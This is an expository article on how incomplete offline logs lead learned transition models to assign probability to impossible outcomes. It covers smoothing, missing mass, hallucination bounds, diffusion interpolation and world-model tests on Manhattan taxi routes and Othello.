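# Incomplete logs and impossible predictions: how gaps in offline data mislead learned sequence models

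## Logged data, transition models and the ways a log can be incomplete

A transition model is a mathematical model that predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and the action taken now. Engineers build such models for robots, cars and medical treatment, mostly by training them on past records, because nobody can write down all the rules by hand. "World model" and "dynamics model" mean much the same thing. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

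A model that learns from an incomplete record can assign non-negligible probability to events that cannot happen. For example, suppose an office building has a reception desk and two doors, A and B. Each visitor either collects a keycard at the desk or walks past it, then tries door A, then door B. Each door opens if the visitor has a card and stays shut otherwise. So on any visit, either both doors open or neither does.

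### What a log contains

The building's computer keeps a log, a file that records what visitors and doors do. Researchers call this logged data, or offline data, when the learner has only the log and cannot add to it.

An action is something the visitor chooses: to collect a card, to walk past, to try a door. An observation is what comes back, here "opens" or "refuses". (The desk always hands over a card on request, so its reply carries no news.) The history is the sequence of actions and observations up to the present step. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment as a function that takes any history and any action and returns a probability for each next observation. In notation this is p(next observation | history, action), where the upright bar means "given". For the building,

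p(B opens | collected card, A opened, try B) = 1

and the probability that B refuses, given the same history and action, is 0.

A state is the set of facts that matter for what comes next. In the building, the state is whether the visitor has a card. A single observation may not reveal the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many different places. The history can help when the latest observation does not. Suppose 60 visitors in 100 collect a card, and someone who cannot see the desk watches door A. Before a visitor tries the door, the the observer knows only that the probability of the visitor having a card is 0.6. Once door A opens, the probability is 1. A belief is a probability distribution like this one over the hidden state, given the history. Murphy also points out that the entire past can always serve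 as the state, though using it takes a lot of computation in practice.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the behaviour policy is the rule, or the group of people, that produced the log. A learned transition model estimates p from the log. Its user can then simulate a trajectory, called a rollout, by drawing the next observation from the model's prediction, adding it to the history, choosing another action and repeating. A rollout in which A opens and B fails to open describes a visit that could never happen.

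### Learning to act from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that scores each step. The program usually learns by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as learning only from previously collected data. Some authors call this "batch" reinforcement learning, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the term because some batch methods gather new data between rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the offline approach as attractive when exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the example of a hospital, which cannot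 run new experiments on past patients and must learn from existing records.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to get a policy from a log. A model-free method learns a policy, or estimates of how much reward each choice will bring, directly from the data. A model-based method first learns a transition model, then plans with it by generating rollouts for candidate policies and looking for the policy with the highest total predicted reward.

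Suppose that stopping at the desk takes a minute, that the reward increases with time saved, and that everyone in the log collected a card, so the model has learned only that doors open. Rollouts for the policy "walk past the desk" may then show both doors opening a minute sooner, and the planner will choose that policy. Trying the policy once in the real building would reveal the mistake, but an offline learner cannot do that. Murphy describes this as the inability to test "counterfactual" predictions by trying them, and he adds that a wrong model is especially harmful offline because no new data will correct it.

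Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the log and those that the new policy leads to. A related term, coverage, describes how well the log represents the states, actions or histories that would arise under the new policy.

### Four gaps

People call a log "incomplete" for several unrelated reasons. The table shows what remains in the log under each gap when one kind of visitor walks past the desk and finds both doors shut.

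| Condition of the log | What it holds about this kind of visitor |
|---|---|
| Complete | walked past; A refused; B refused |
| The history never occurred | nothing, because no such visitor came |
| A variable was never recorded | A refused; B refused |
| An entry was lost | walked past; (blank); B refused |
| The trajectory was cut short | walked past; A refused |

Histories that never occurred are the hardest gap to notice, because the log may accurately record everything that did happen. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes an example in a test environment called Lava. A dataset of only successful demonstrations may never show what happens when the agent walks into the lava, so the researchers added failed episodes and any available episodes that ran out of time. Elsewhere, the program that produced the demonstrations never pushed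 a gripper into the edge of its row, so nobody could tell from the data what would happen there.

A hidden variable is one that was never recorded. In the building, the visitor's card is hidden if the desk has no connection to the computer, because no cards then appear in the log. Door A seems to open or stay shut by chance, although door B always does whatever A did. A hidden variable causes more trouble when it influences both the logged action and the outcome, which is called confounding. Steier describes doctors who choose treatments based partly on private information or clinical intuition that never enters the chart. If the same unrecorded facts also affect the patient's recovery, the association between treatment and recovery in the log is not the effect of the treatment.

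A log has lost entries when it has a field for a value and usually records it, but some values are missing. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, give the example of a doctor who works from heart rate and temperature, and who at one step finds a blank symbol where the heart rate should be. They isolate this gap from the others by assuming that the transition probabilities are already known and that the behaviour policy has some chance of reaching every reachable state, so no reachable state is absent merely because the policy never goes there. They also distinguish three types of missing data by what the chance of a loss depends on.

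Some entries go missing without leaving a blank, so the reader cannot tell that anything was lost. *Estimating the transition matrix of a Markov chain observed at random times* (2014) studies a sequence of states in which the observer sees only some of the states and does not know how many steps separate each observed state from the next. If the line for door A is missing from the building's log in this way, the attempt at door B looks like the visitor's first.

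A record can be cut short in the log itself or in the model's context, the most recent part of the log that the model reads. If the computer closes every file at six o'clock, the record of a visitor who is then between the doors ends after door A and holds no evidence about door B either way. Even when the log is complete, the context may leave out earlier events. Murphy explains that storing and processing all past observations takes a lot of time and space, so designers usually settle for an approximate summary. If the context holds only the attempt at door B, the model can't use the records of the card and door A, even though they are in the file. At the moment of prediction, this may look just like a variable that nobody recorded, but a longer context helps only if the file contains the missing information.

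### Impossible, implausible and unsupported

An impossible outcome has a true probability of zero given the history and action, while an implausible one has a very small but nonzero probability. If the locks in the building jammed once in ten thousand attempts, a refusal to a cardholder would be implausible, and the rule that "one of each" cannot happen would be false. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with sentences: an explorer is unlikely to give a car a parking ticket, and a brake cannot give it one. *Shades of Zero* (2025) adds a category of inconceivable events beyond the impossible ones, but this makes no difference for a transition model because the correct probability is zero in both cases.

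Whether either word applies depends on what the history contains. When the log omits the desk, "A opens" is a possible outcome for every visitor at the start, because the history does not yet show who has a card.

A prediction is unsupported when the log contains little or no data near the history or action in question. Such a prediction may be right or wrong. For example, if the model trained only on cardholders predicts that A refuses a visitor without a card, the prediction is unsupported but correct.

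Statisticians have long made a similar distinction about empty cells in tables of counts. *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) describes a sampling zero as one that arises by chance and might not be zero in another sample, and a structural zero as one that has a logical reason behind it. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) gives the example of a deceased patient with a pulse as a structural zero. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) uses the term differently and counts deliberate exclusion during sampling among the causes of structural zeros. For a transition model, such an exclusion would be a gap in the log rather than an impossible transition.

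### Why the log cannot show that something is impossible

Suppose a second building has unlocked doors. If every visitor to both buildings collects a card, the two logs are identical. Yet "walked past, A opened" is impossible in the first building and ordinary in the second. Because the logs are identical, no method of analysis can use them to distinguish the buildings.

Abel and colleagues call a history realizable, for a given policy and environment, if it can occur with non-zero probability when the two interact. That probability is a product with two factors for each step, the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the environment returns the observation, so a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. The ambiguity arises because a zero from either source keeps the history out of the log, and the log does not show which source it was. In the first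 building's log, "Collected card, A opened, B refused" is absent because the environment's factor is zero, while "Walked past, A refused, B refused" is absent because the policy's factor is zero.

Many records of what followed the same history can limit how often an unseen outcome occurs, but they can't rule it out. Suppose 1,000 cardholders went through A and tried B, and B opened every time. If B refused such attempts at random at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no refusals would still be 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. That chance doesn't fall to 0.05 until the refusal rate reaches about 3 in 1,000, which can serve as an upper limit on the rate. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it shrinks with more data but never reaches zero. Visitors without a card made no attempts, so the log sets no limit on their refusal rate. The calculation also assumes that attempts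 are independent and that the locks will work tomorrow as they do today.

Knowledge that something is impossible therefore has to come at least partly from outside the data, such as from the wiring diagram, the rules of a game, or an assumption that the analyst is willing to defend. Work on Markov chains, models in which the next state depends only on the present one, makes this outside knowledge explicit. *MAP segmentation in Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2020) assumes that the impossible transitions are known in advance and keeps their probabilities at zero throughout. *Data Reduction in Markov model using EM algorithm* (2018) also fixes the positions of the zeros before any data arrive. Its example is chronic illness, where a patient's condition "usually deteriorates", but that wording allows for occasional improvement, which a zero probability would rule out.

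### The probability on impossible outcomes

Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. After a history h and an action a, the total probability that the model puts on impossible outcomes is

I(h, a) = Σ q(o | h, a), summed over every observation o for which p(o | h, a) = 0.

If the visitor has collected a card, A has opened, and the model gives 0.9 to "B opens" and 0.1 to "B refuses", then I is 0.1. The quantity leaves out other kinds of error. Suppose the log omits the desk and 60 visitors in 100 have cards. A model that gives 0.9 to "A opens" is then badly wrong, but I is zero because both outcomes are possible. The quantity also differs from the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item drawn from the source is absent from the data.

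Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a similar quantity in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and define a language model's error rate as the total probability it assigns to the errors. They assume the training data contains no errors, just as a correct door log contains no impossible visits. In the simplest version of their analysis the set of errors is fixed, but for a transition model it changes with the history. For example, "B refuses" is in the set after a visitor has collected a card, but not after a visitor has walked past.

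The history h must be possible, because after an impossible step in a rollout there may be no true continuation to compare the model with. I is defined for one history and one action at a time, so any average depends on which histories are included. For example, a model trained only on cardholders can have I = 0 after every history in its log, but I = 1 at door A for the first visitor who walks past the desk.

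## Why a model gives probability to outcomes after histories it never saw

Most transition models learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the model's numbers to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. In notation, training looks for the q that maximises

Σ log q(oᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ), summed over every step i in the log.

This sum has no term for a history and action that the log does not contain. Suppose the model is a table with a row of probabilities for each history and action. If the log contains n attempts at door A by cardholders, and the door opened k times, the best entry for "opens" in that row is k/n. The row for visitors who walked past the desk does not affect the sum, so any probabilities in it fit the log equally well.

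Most models use the same few parameters for many histories, so the values fitted to the recorded histories also determine the predictions for all the others. For example, a model of whether a building's door opens for a visitor might compute a score b + wc, where c is 1 for a visitor with a card and 0 otherwise, and give "opens" the probability 1/(1 + e^−score). If everyone in the log has a card, fitting the log constrains only the sum b + w. With b = 5 and w = 0, the model gives "opens" a probability of 0.993 for every visitor. With b = −5 and w = 10, it gives 0.993 for cardholders and 0.007 for everyone else. Both settings fit the log equally well, but only the second predicts correctly for visitors without cards.

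The training procedure then determines which setting the model ends up with. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to improve the fit. Here b and w always move by the same amount, because c is 1 in every record, so if both start at zero they stay equal. When b + w reaches 5, b is 2.5, and the model gives "opens" a probability of 0.92 for a visitor without a card. More training on the same log raises b and makes this prediction worse. If the programmer had coded "no card" as −1 instead of 0, which is equally consistent with the log, the score for such a visitor would be b − w = 0 and the prediction would be 0.5.

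### Softmax and smoothing

When there are many possible observations, a neural network usually computes a score z for each one and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

q(o) = e^z(o) / Σ e^z, where the sum runs over all candidate observations.

An exponential is never zero, so every candidate gets some probability, even after a history with millions of records. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a language model with this property must sometimes produce false text, but only rarely if the probability of false text is small. But small probabilities can add up. If 50,000 candidates are impossible and each gets a probability of one in a million, the total probability on impossible outcomes, I, is 0.05.

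Models that count have the opposite problem, because k/n is zero for every outcome missing from the log, including the possible ones. A traditional remedy is add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every candidate outcome before dividing. Suppose there are ten candidates, only two of them are possible, and the log holds one observation after the history in question. The observed outcome then has a count of 2 and the other nine have a count of 1 each, for a total of 11. The eight impossible outcomes together get a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73. After n observations they get 8/(n + 10), which is about 0.07 at 100 observations and reaches 0.01 only at 790.

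Adding 0.1 instead of 1 lowers the total probability of the impossible outcomes after one observation to 0.4. It also lowers the probability of the possible outcome that hasn't occurred yet, from 1/11 to 1/20, because smoothing gives all unseen outcomes the same probability.

### Averages between separated outcomes

A model can also put probability on impossible outcomes after a history it has seen many times. Suppose there is a wall between −1 and +1, and a robot's next position is always one of those two points, equally often. A modeller who fits a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, by maximum likelihood gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density peaks at 0, where it is 1.65 times as high as at −1 or +1. If the wall runs from −0.5 to +0.5, the model assigns a probability of 0.38 to positions inside it. More observations would not help, because the best-fitting Gaussian would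 stay the same.

Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, describe the same problem in models trained to output a single number that minimises squared error. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome, and the average of two physically valid outcomes may not be valid. They recommend mixture density networks, which predict several Gaussians and a weight for each. With one Gaussian of standard deviation 0.2 at each of the robot's two positions, the probability of being inside the wall falls from 0.38 to about 0.006. They also tested the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions switch chaotically between two lobes. Trajectories simulated with the squared-error model drifted outward, and changing only the model's output to a mixture made the mismatch with the true trajectories 27 times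 smaller.

Models with discrete outcomes also average over different histories if their form makes them treat those histories as the same. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. The right continuation is "her mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "his mind" after "He lost it and was completely out of". Both beginnings end in "out of", so the model has to give the same prediction for both. If the two beginnings are equally common, its error rate is at least 1/2. The same would happen in the building if half the visitors had cards and the model's only input were "try B". If the model gives probability r to "opens", then I is 1 − r for cardholders and r for the others, so the average is 1/2 for any r.

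More flexible models reduce the averaging but do not remove it. A diffusion model generates a sample by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. A neural network guides each step by estimating the score, which here means the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained such a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3. They then generated 100 million numbers, some of which fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. Fewer fell there when the training set was larger or the clusters were farther apart. The exact score changes sharply halfway between two clusters, but the network had learned a smoother version. When the researchers used the exact score instead, no samples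 fell between clusters, which is good evidence that the smoothing was the cause.

Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, plotted 100,000 samples in a similar experiment and counted 250 such samples. With clusters in two dimensions, they counted 1,627. Other measurements use training images that follow a strict rule. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built three such datasets in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. All the rates below are for 1,000 denoising steps.

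| Measurement | Rule that every training image follows | Generated images that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Aithal and colleagues, simple shapes | no shape appears twice | about 5% |
| Chandran and colleagues, simple shapes | no shape appears twice | 6.0% |
| Fu and colleagues, simple shapes | no shape appears twice, at least one appears | 0.6% |
| Fu and colleagues, mugs, apples and clocks | no kind of object appears twice, at least one appears | 5% |
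| Fu and colleagues, photographs of hands | five fingers | 11% |

The tenfold difference between similar sets of shapes suggests that the rate depends heavily on the details of the data and training. Faster sampling methods with 25 to 100 steps gave higher rates in all three of Fu and colleagues' datasets, up to 16% for hands. Aithal and colleagues only hypothesize that models produce hands with the wrong number of fingers by interpolating between two kinds of hand, and the wrong number alone doesn't prove it. The evidence for interpolation is stronger for the clusters of numbers, where the model's score can be compared with the exact one.

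A sample between clusters tends to stay invalid. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* reports an experiment that started some denoising runs from the midpoint between two noisy samples.

That 2026 paper found that the model rarely recovered from such a start. A planning system can fail in a similar way. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) shows a planned route for a simulated ant robot that passes through maze walls, probably because the pieces of the route were poorly coordinated.

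The existing corrections have drawbacks. Chandran and colleagues sharpened the learned score during sampling, which cut the share of images with repeated shapes from 6.0% to 2.1% but raised the share of blank images from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the share of good images stayed at 92%. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025), Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues argue that some interpolation is useful. A hand with a skin tone between two recorded ones is a valid new hand, while a hand halfway between two finger positions may have six fingers. They sharpened the score only between categories chosen in advance, which removed over 70% of the invalid images of shapes and about 45% of the invalid hands. Choosing suitable categories again requires knowledge from outside the data.

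### How many histories a log leaves out

A log can be very large and still contain few of the histories that its own source produces. Suppose a visitor makes a series of choices between two corridors, each at random. Twenty choices give 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely histories. After 100,000 independent visits, the probability that the next visitor's history is new is

(1 − 1/1,048,576)^100,000 ≈ 0.91.

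The table shows how this depends on the number of choices.

| Choices | Possible histories | Chance that the next history is new, after 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 5% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 47% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 91% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 99.7% |

The same log therefore covers the start of a visit thoroughly but barely covers the end. Even with ten times as many visits, 39% of histories of twenty choices would be new. Real choices are rarely this random, so common routes would repeat more often.

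The chance that the next item is new is the missing mass. It can be estimated without knowing how many histories are possible, by a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the source produces item j with probability pⱼ, and the log holds n independent draws. Item j is absent from the log with probability (1 − pⱼ)^n, so the expected missing mass is

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^n.

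Item j appears exactly once with probability npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1), because any of the n draws could be the one that produced it. Adding this up over all items and dividing by n gives the expected share of draws whose item appears only once:

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1).

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, and one more draw makes almost no difference in a large log. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore the number of items seen exactly once, divided by n. In the log of 100,000 visits, about 90,900 histories should appear exactly once, so the estimate is 0.91, which matches the direct calculation.

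The estimate applies only to further draws from the same source. If 1,000 visitors all collect a card and pass both doors, no history appears exactly once, and the estimate is zero. Zero is reasonable for the next visitor under the same behaviour policy, but it gives no information about a policy of walking past the desk.

### When missing mass leads to false output

A history that is missing from the training data doesn't necessarily lead to a false prediction. Every sequence of corridors is possible, so a model of those visits can't produce an impossible one, even though 91% of the sequences are missing from that data.

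Kalai and Vempala proved that missing mass leads to false output under certain conditions. In their setting, n training documents come independently from one fixed source. Each contains at most one "factoid", a statement such as who ate what, where and when. The training documents contain only true statements, but far more plausible statements are false than true. Kalai and Vempala also assume regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives probability z have an average probability of z under the source.

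With a probability of at least 99%, the rate of false output is then at least

share of statements seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

The training data contains only some of the statements its source can produce, so a calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly the same total probability that the source gives them. Nothing in the data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so most of that probability goes to false statements. If half the statements about people's lunches appear exactly once in the data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule.

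Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to models that may answer "I don't know". This brings it closer to transition models, where the history and action take the place of the question. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With N training examples and at least E wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

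share of questions seen exactly once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Maximum likelihood tends to make δ small, because if δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would improve the fit. A sufficiently flexible model that has finished training should therefore have little miscalibration left.

Suppose each door in a large chain of buildings displays its own fixed, randomly chosen four-digit number when a visitor presses a button. The log holds a million presses, and 200,000 of them are at doors that appear only once. Each door has 9,999 wrong numbers, so a calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0002 − 0.118, or about 0.08. A proven upper bound also implies that some calibrated model has an error rate of no more than about 0.21.

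Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid false output by giving up calibration. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose at most K statements are true, and |U| statements are unseen and all equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|. If a model gives probability to even one of them, the probability that all its possible output is true is also at most K/|U|. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, this probability is at most 0.001. In the same case, there is a 99% chance that at least 90% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

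This result does not require calibration or the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities of appearing. However, its lower bound on the false output rate depends much less on the missing mass, which it divides by K + 1. With 1,000 true statements and a missing mass of 0.5, the bound is only about 0.0004, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of invalid output closely followed the rate of new output. But they counted a text as valid if it could be a review, which is a much looser test than whether a transition can happen.

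### From isolated facts to transitions

Some of these assumptions, such as error-free data, suit a transition log well. Separate visits may be independent, but the steps within a visit are not, so it makes sense to count whole histories. The argument about calibration applies to any flexible model trained by maximum likelihood.

The assumption that false items far outnumber true ones holds only for some kinds of prediction. It is reasonable for camera images, since almost all arrangements of pixels are impossible as the next frame. It fails for a door that can only open or refuse, because there is only one wrong answer. The term 2/E in the bound for questions is then 2, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Predicting whole visits to the building helps little. Of the eight combinations of card or no card, A opening or refusing, and B opening or refusing, two are possible and six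 are not. The term 300 × 2/6 in Kalai and Vempala's bound is then 100, so that bound guarantees nothing either.

Regularity is the hardest assumption to carry over because what happens at one door usually helps to predict what happens at others, and B's reply follows from A's. Kalai and Vempala discuss a milder version of this problem, in which knowing what someone ate for lunch rules out every other lunch for that person that day. Their proof can allow for this, but the bound weakens as the facts become more predictable. The random door numbers in the chain of buildings satisfy regularity because no door's number helps to predict another's, but the keycard rule violates it because the same rule covers every visitor.

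The bounds also assume that the questions in use come from the same source as those in training. A planner that tries a new policy breaks this assumption, so the model's error rate may be far higher than the bound. A standard transition model also has no "I don't know" outcome, so it has to divide all its probability among observations even when the log contains no relevant data.

### Valid output at the cost of completeness

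A model can avoid false output if it does not have to cover everything that is possible. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes two trivial extremes. A model that only repeats its training examples makes no false statements but has no breadth. At the other extreme, a model has full breadth because it can output every string, but it has no protection against falsehoods.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that a generator can learn to produce valid strings it has never seen. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must output a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that output is in the language. The paper proves that for any countable list there is a method that, after some finite time, outputs only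 new strings from the chosen language. The method uses no probabilities, so calibration plays no part.

Suppose the list has two languages, one with all strings and one with only the strings of even length. If every string so far has even length, the generator can't identify the language, but it can still output new strings of even length, since they are valid in both. Similarly, for the two buildings with identical logs, one with locks and one without, a generator could produce only visits by cardholders, since those are possible in both buildings.

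A planner, however, chooses the history and action, then queries the model for the next outcome. If the query is about a visitor who walks past the desk, the model can't output a cardholder's visit instead. The only safe option is for the model to return no prediction, which gives the planner no information about that policy.

Even a generator that chooses its own output may have to leave out much of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method may generate from an ever smaller part of it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, for lists of languages where no learner can eventually identify the right one, no generator in a large class can be valid and also cover the whole language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) finds the same conflict between validity and breadth under every formal definition of breadth that earlier work proposed.

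Later work measures breadth as a proportion, following *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recall their earlier result that a valid generator can always cover half of the language when the strings have a fixed order. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. For some lists, though, every valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. In a transition model, such a region could be all the visits that begin by walking past the desk.

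*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that occasional false output makes breadth possible when the generator must also produce strings promptly. But *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list for which no amount of false output increases breadth.

### Structure that histories share

A model can also predict correctly after a history it has never seen, if that history has something in common with recorded ones. Suppose a button switches a door between locked and unlocked. The door starts locked, and at each of twenty steps a visitor randomly presses the button or leaves it alone. The visitor then tries the door, which opens if the number of presses is odd.

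After 100,000 visits, a table with one row per history has no data for 91% of new visits. If it gives each reply a probability of 0.5 in those cases, I is 0.5 there and averages about 0.45 over all visits. A model that tracks only whether the door is locked has two cases to learn, with about 50,000 visits for each. It can predict every reply correctly, including those after the roughly 950,000 histories missing from the log. The missing mass is the same for both models because it depends only on the log and its source.

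Shared structure can also produce wrong predictions. Suppose the log shows visitors without cards only at door A, which never opens for them. A model that uses the same weight for "has a card" at both doors will predict that B won't open for them either. That prediction holds if the doors have the same kind of lock, but not if B's lock is broken. Researchers have used street maps and chess games, where the true rules are known, to study whether trained networks find the right structure.

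New data from the same source can test the model of the button, because about 91 in 100 new visits will have histories that were not in the training log. If the model has only memorised its data, that will show up as errors on those visits. This test won't work for the model trained only on cardholders, because nobody walks past the desk under that policy.

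## Tests where the true rules are known: street maps and chess

A log can't show that something is impossible, so counting a model's impossible predictions requires a separate source that defines which continuations are valid, such as a street map or the rules of chess. With that source, a tester can also check the model's predictions on invented histories that aren't in the log.

The models in these tests predict the next move of a taxi or a chess player, whereas a transition model predicts how the environment responds to an action. An impossible outcome here is a move that the street map or the rules of chess don't allow.

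### How a useless model can pass

The usual test takes a model's most probable next move after each recorded history and counts how often it is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with no information about the state of the game can score highly on this test. Its example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

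Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model matches the rules exactly if its next-step predictions are right after every valid history. Being right after nearly every history is a much weaker guarantee, because two different states can allow the same next move and differ only later. For example, if the door log omits the desk, a model that always predicts "opens" is visibly wrong only when a visitor without a card tries door B.

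### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues generated three kinds of routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. "Shortest paths" are the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. "Noisy shortest paths" are the shortest routes between the same points after the streets are randomly lengthened to imitate traffic. "Random walks" start anywhere and take random legal turns, and the destination is wherever the walk ends. Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination and then the turns as compass directions. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on each kind of route.

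All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. The researchers then looked at longer stretches.

The compression test uses two different routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are valid after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after one route, and the pair fails if the model gives any turn in them a probability below 1% after the other route.

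The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states, using continuations that only one of the states allows. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the route that allows them and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that agree with the map.

Finally, the researchers forced detours. At each step, they had a fixed probability of replacing the model's turn with another legal one that still left a valid route to the destination.

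| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random turn at 10% of steps | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, random turn at 75% of steps | 0% | 0% | 74% |
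| Valid routes, model's lowest-ranked legal turn at 75% of steps | 0% | 0% | 51% |

Size can't be the main reason for the random-walk model's lead. It did have the most routes to learn from, and its network had 1.5 billion parameters, against 89 million for the shortest-path model. But the noisy-shortest-path model had the same large network and did no better than the shortest-path model. It also processed more data in total than the random-walk model, because training went through its 1.7 billion tokens (the units in which a model reads a sequence) five times and through the 4.7 billion random-walk tokens only once. Shortest routes contain no pointless turns, so a forced detour soon produces a history unlike anything in the training data.

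Tests on the board game Othello gave a similar result. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own moves, 5% of the championship model's games stayed valid, compared with 97% for the model trained on synthetic games.

The compression scores depend heavily on the 1% cutoff. Some cutoff is necessary, because softmax gives every turn a nonzero probability. The random-walk model's compression score is 0.50 in the table, but it falls to 0.16 with a cutoff of 10% and rises to 0.99 with a cutoff of one in a million. At one in a million, however, distinction recall falls to 0.11, because almost any turn after any route passes the cutoff. At one in 10,000 the model does fairly well on both measures, with compression of 0.79 and distinction recall of 0.97.

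The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. A program processed 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and used true streets wherever it could. It added a false street at a route's first impossible turn, choosing the street that made as many of the following turns as possible valid. The map has streets labelled north-west that face east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and randomly changed a turn in about 20% of them, the same share of routes that the model got wrong. The map drawn from these altered routes stayed much closer to the real one, so isolated random mistakes can't explain the model's errors.

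### A wrong map or a wrong position

The control does not rule out that the model could be wrong about the taxi's current position. Even a model with a perfect map would then make impossible turns, because it would choose turns that fit the streets around some other intersection. The drawing program would add false streets to accommodate them.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and concluded that this is what happens. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to place the taxi next to its goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

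The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the pattern for the true position is weak, a different one can dominate, and the model may predict a turn that is legal only at the other intersection. This produced an illegal turn on 8.5% of test rides. Of these failures, 57.4% happened when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move reduced the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7% and raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

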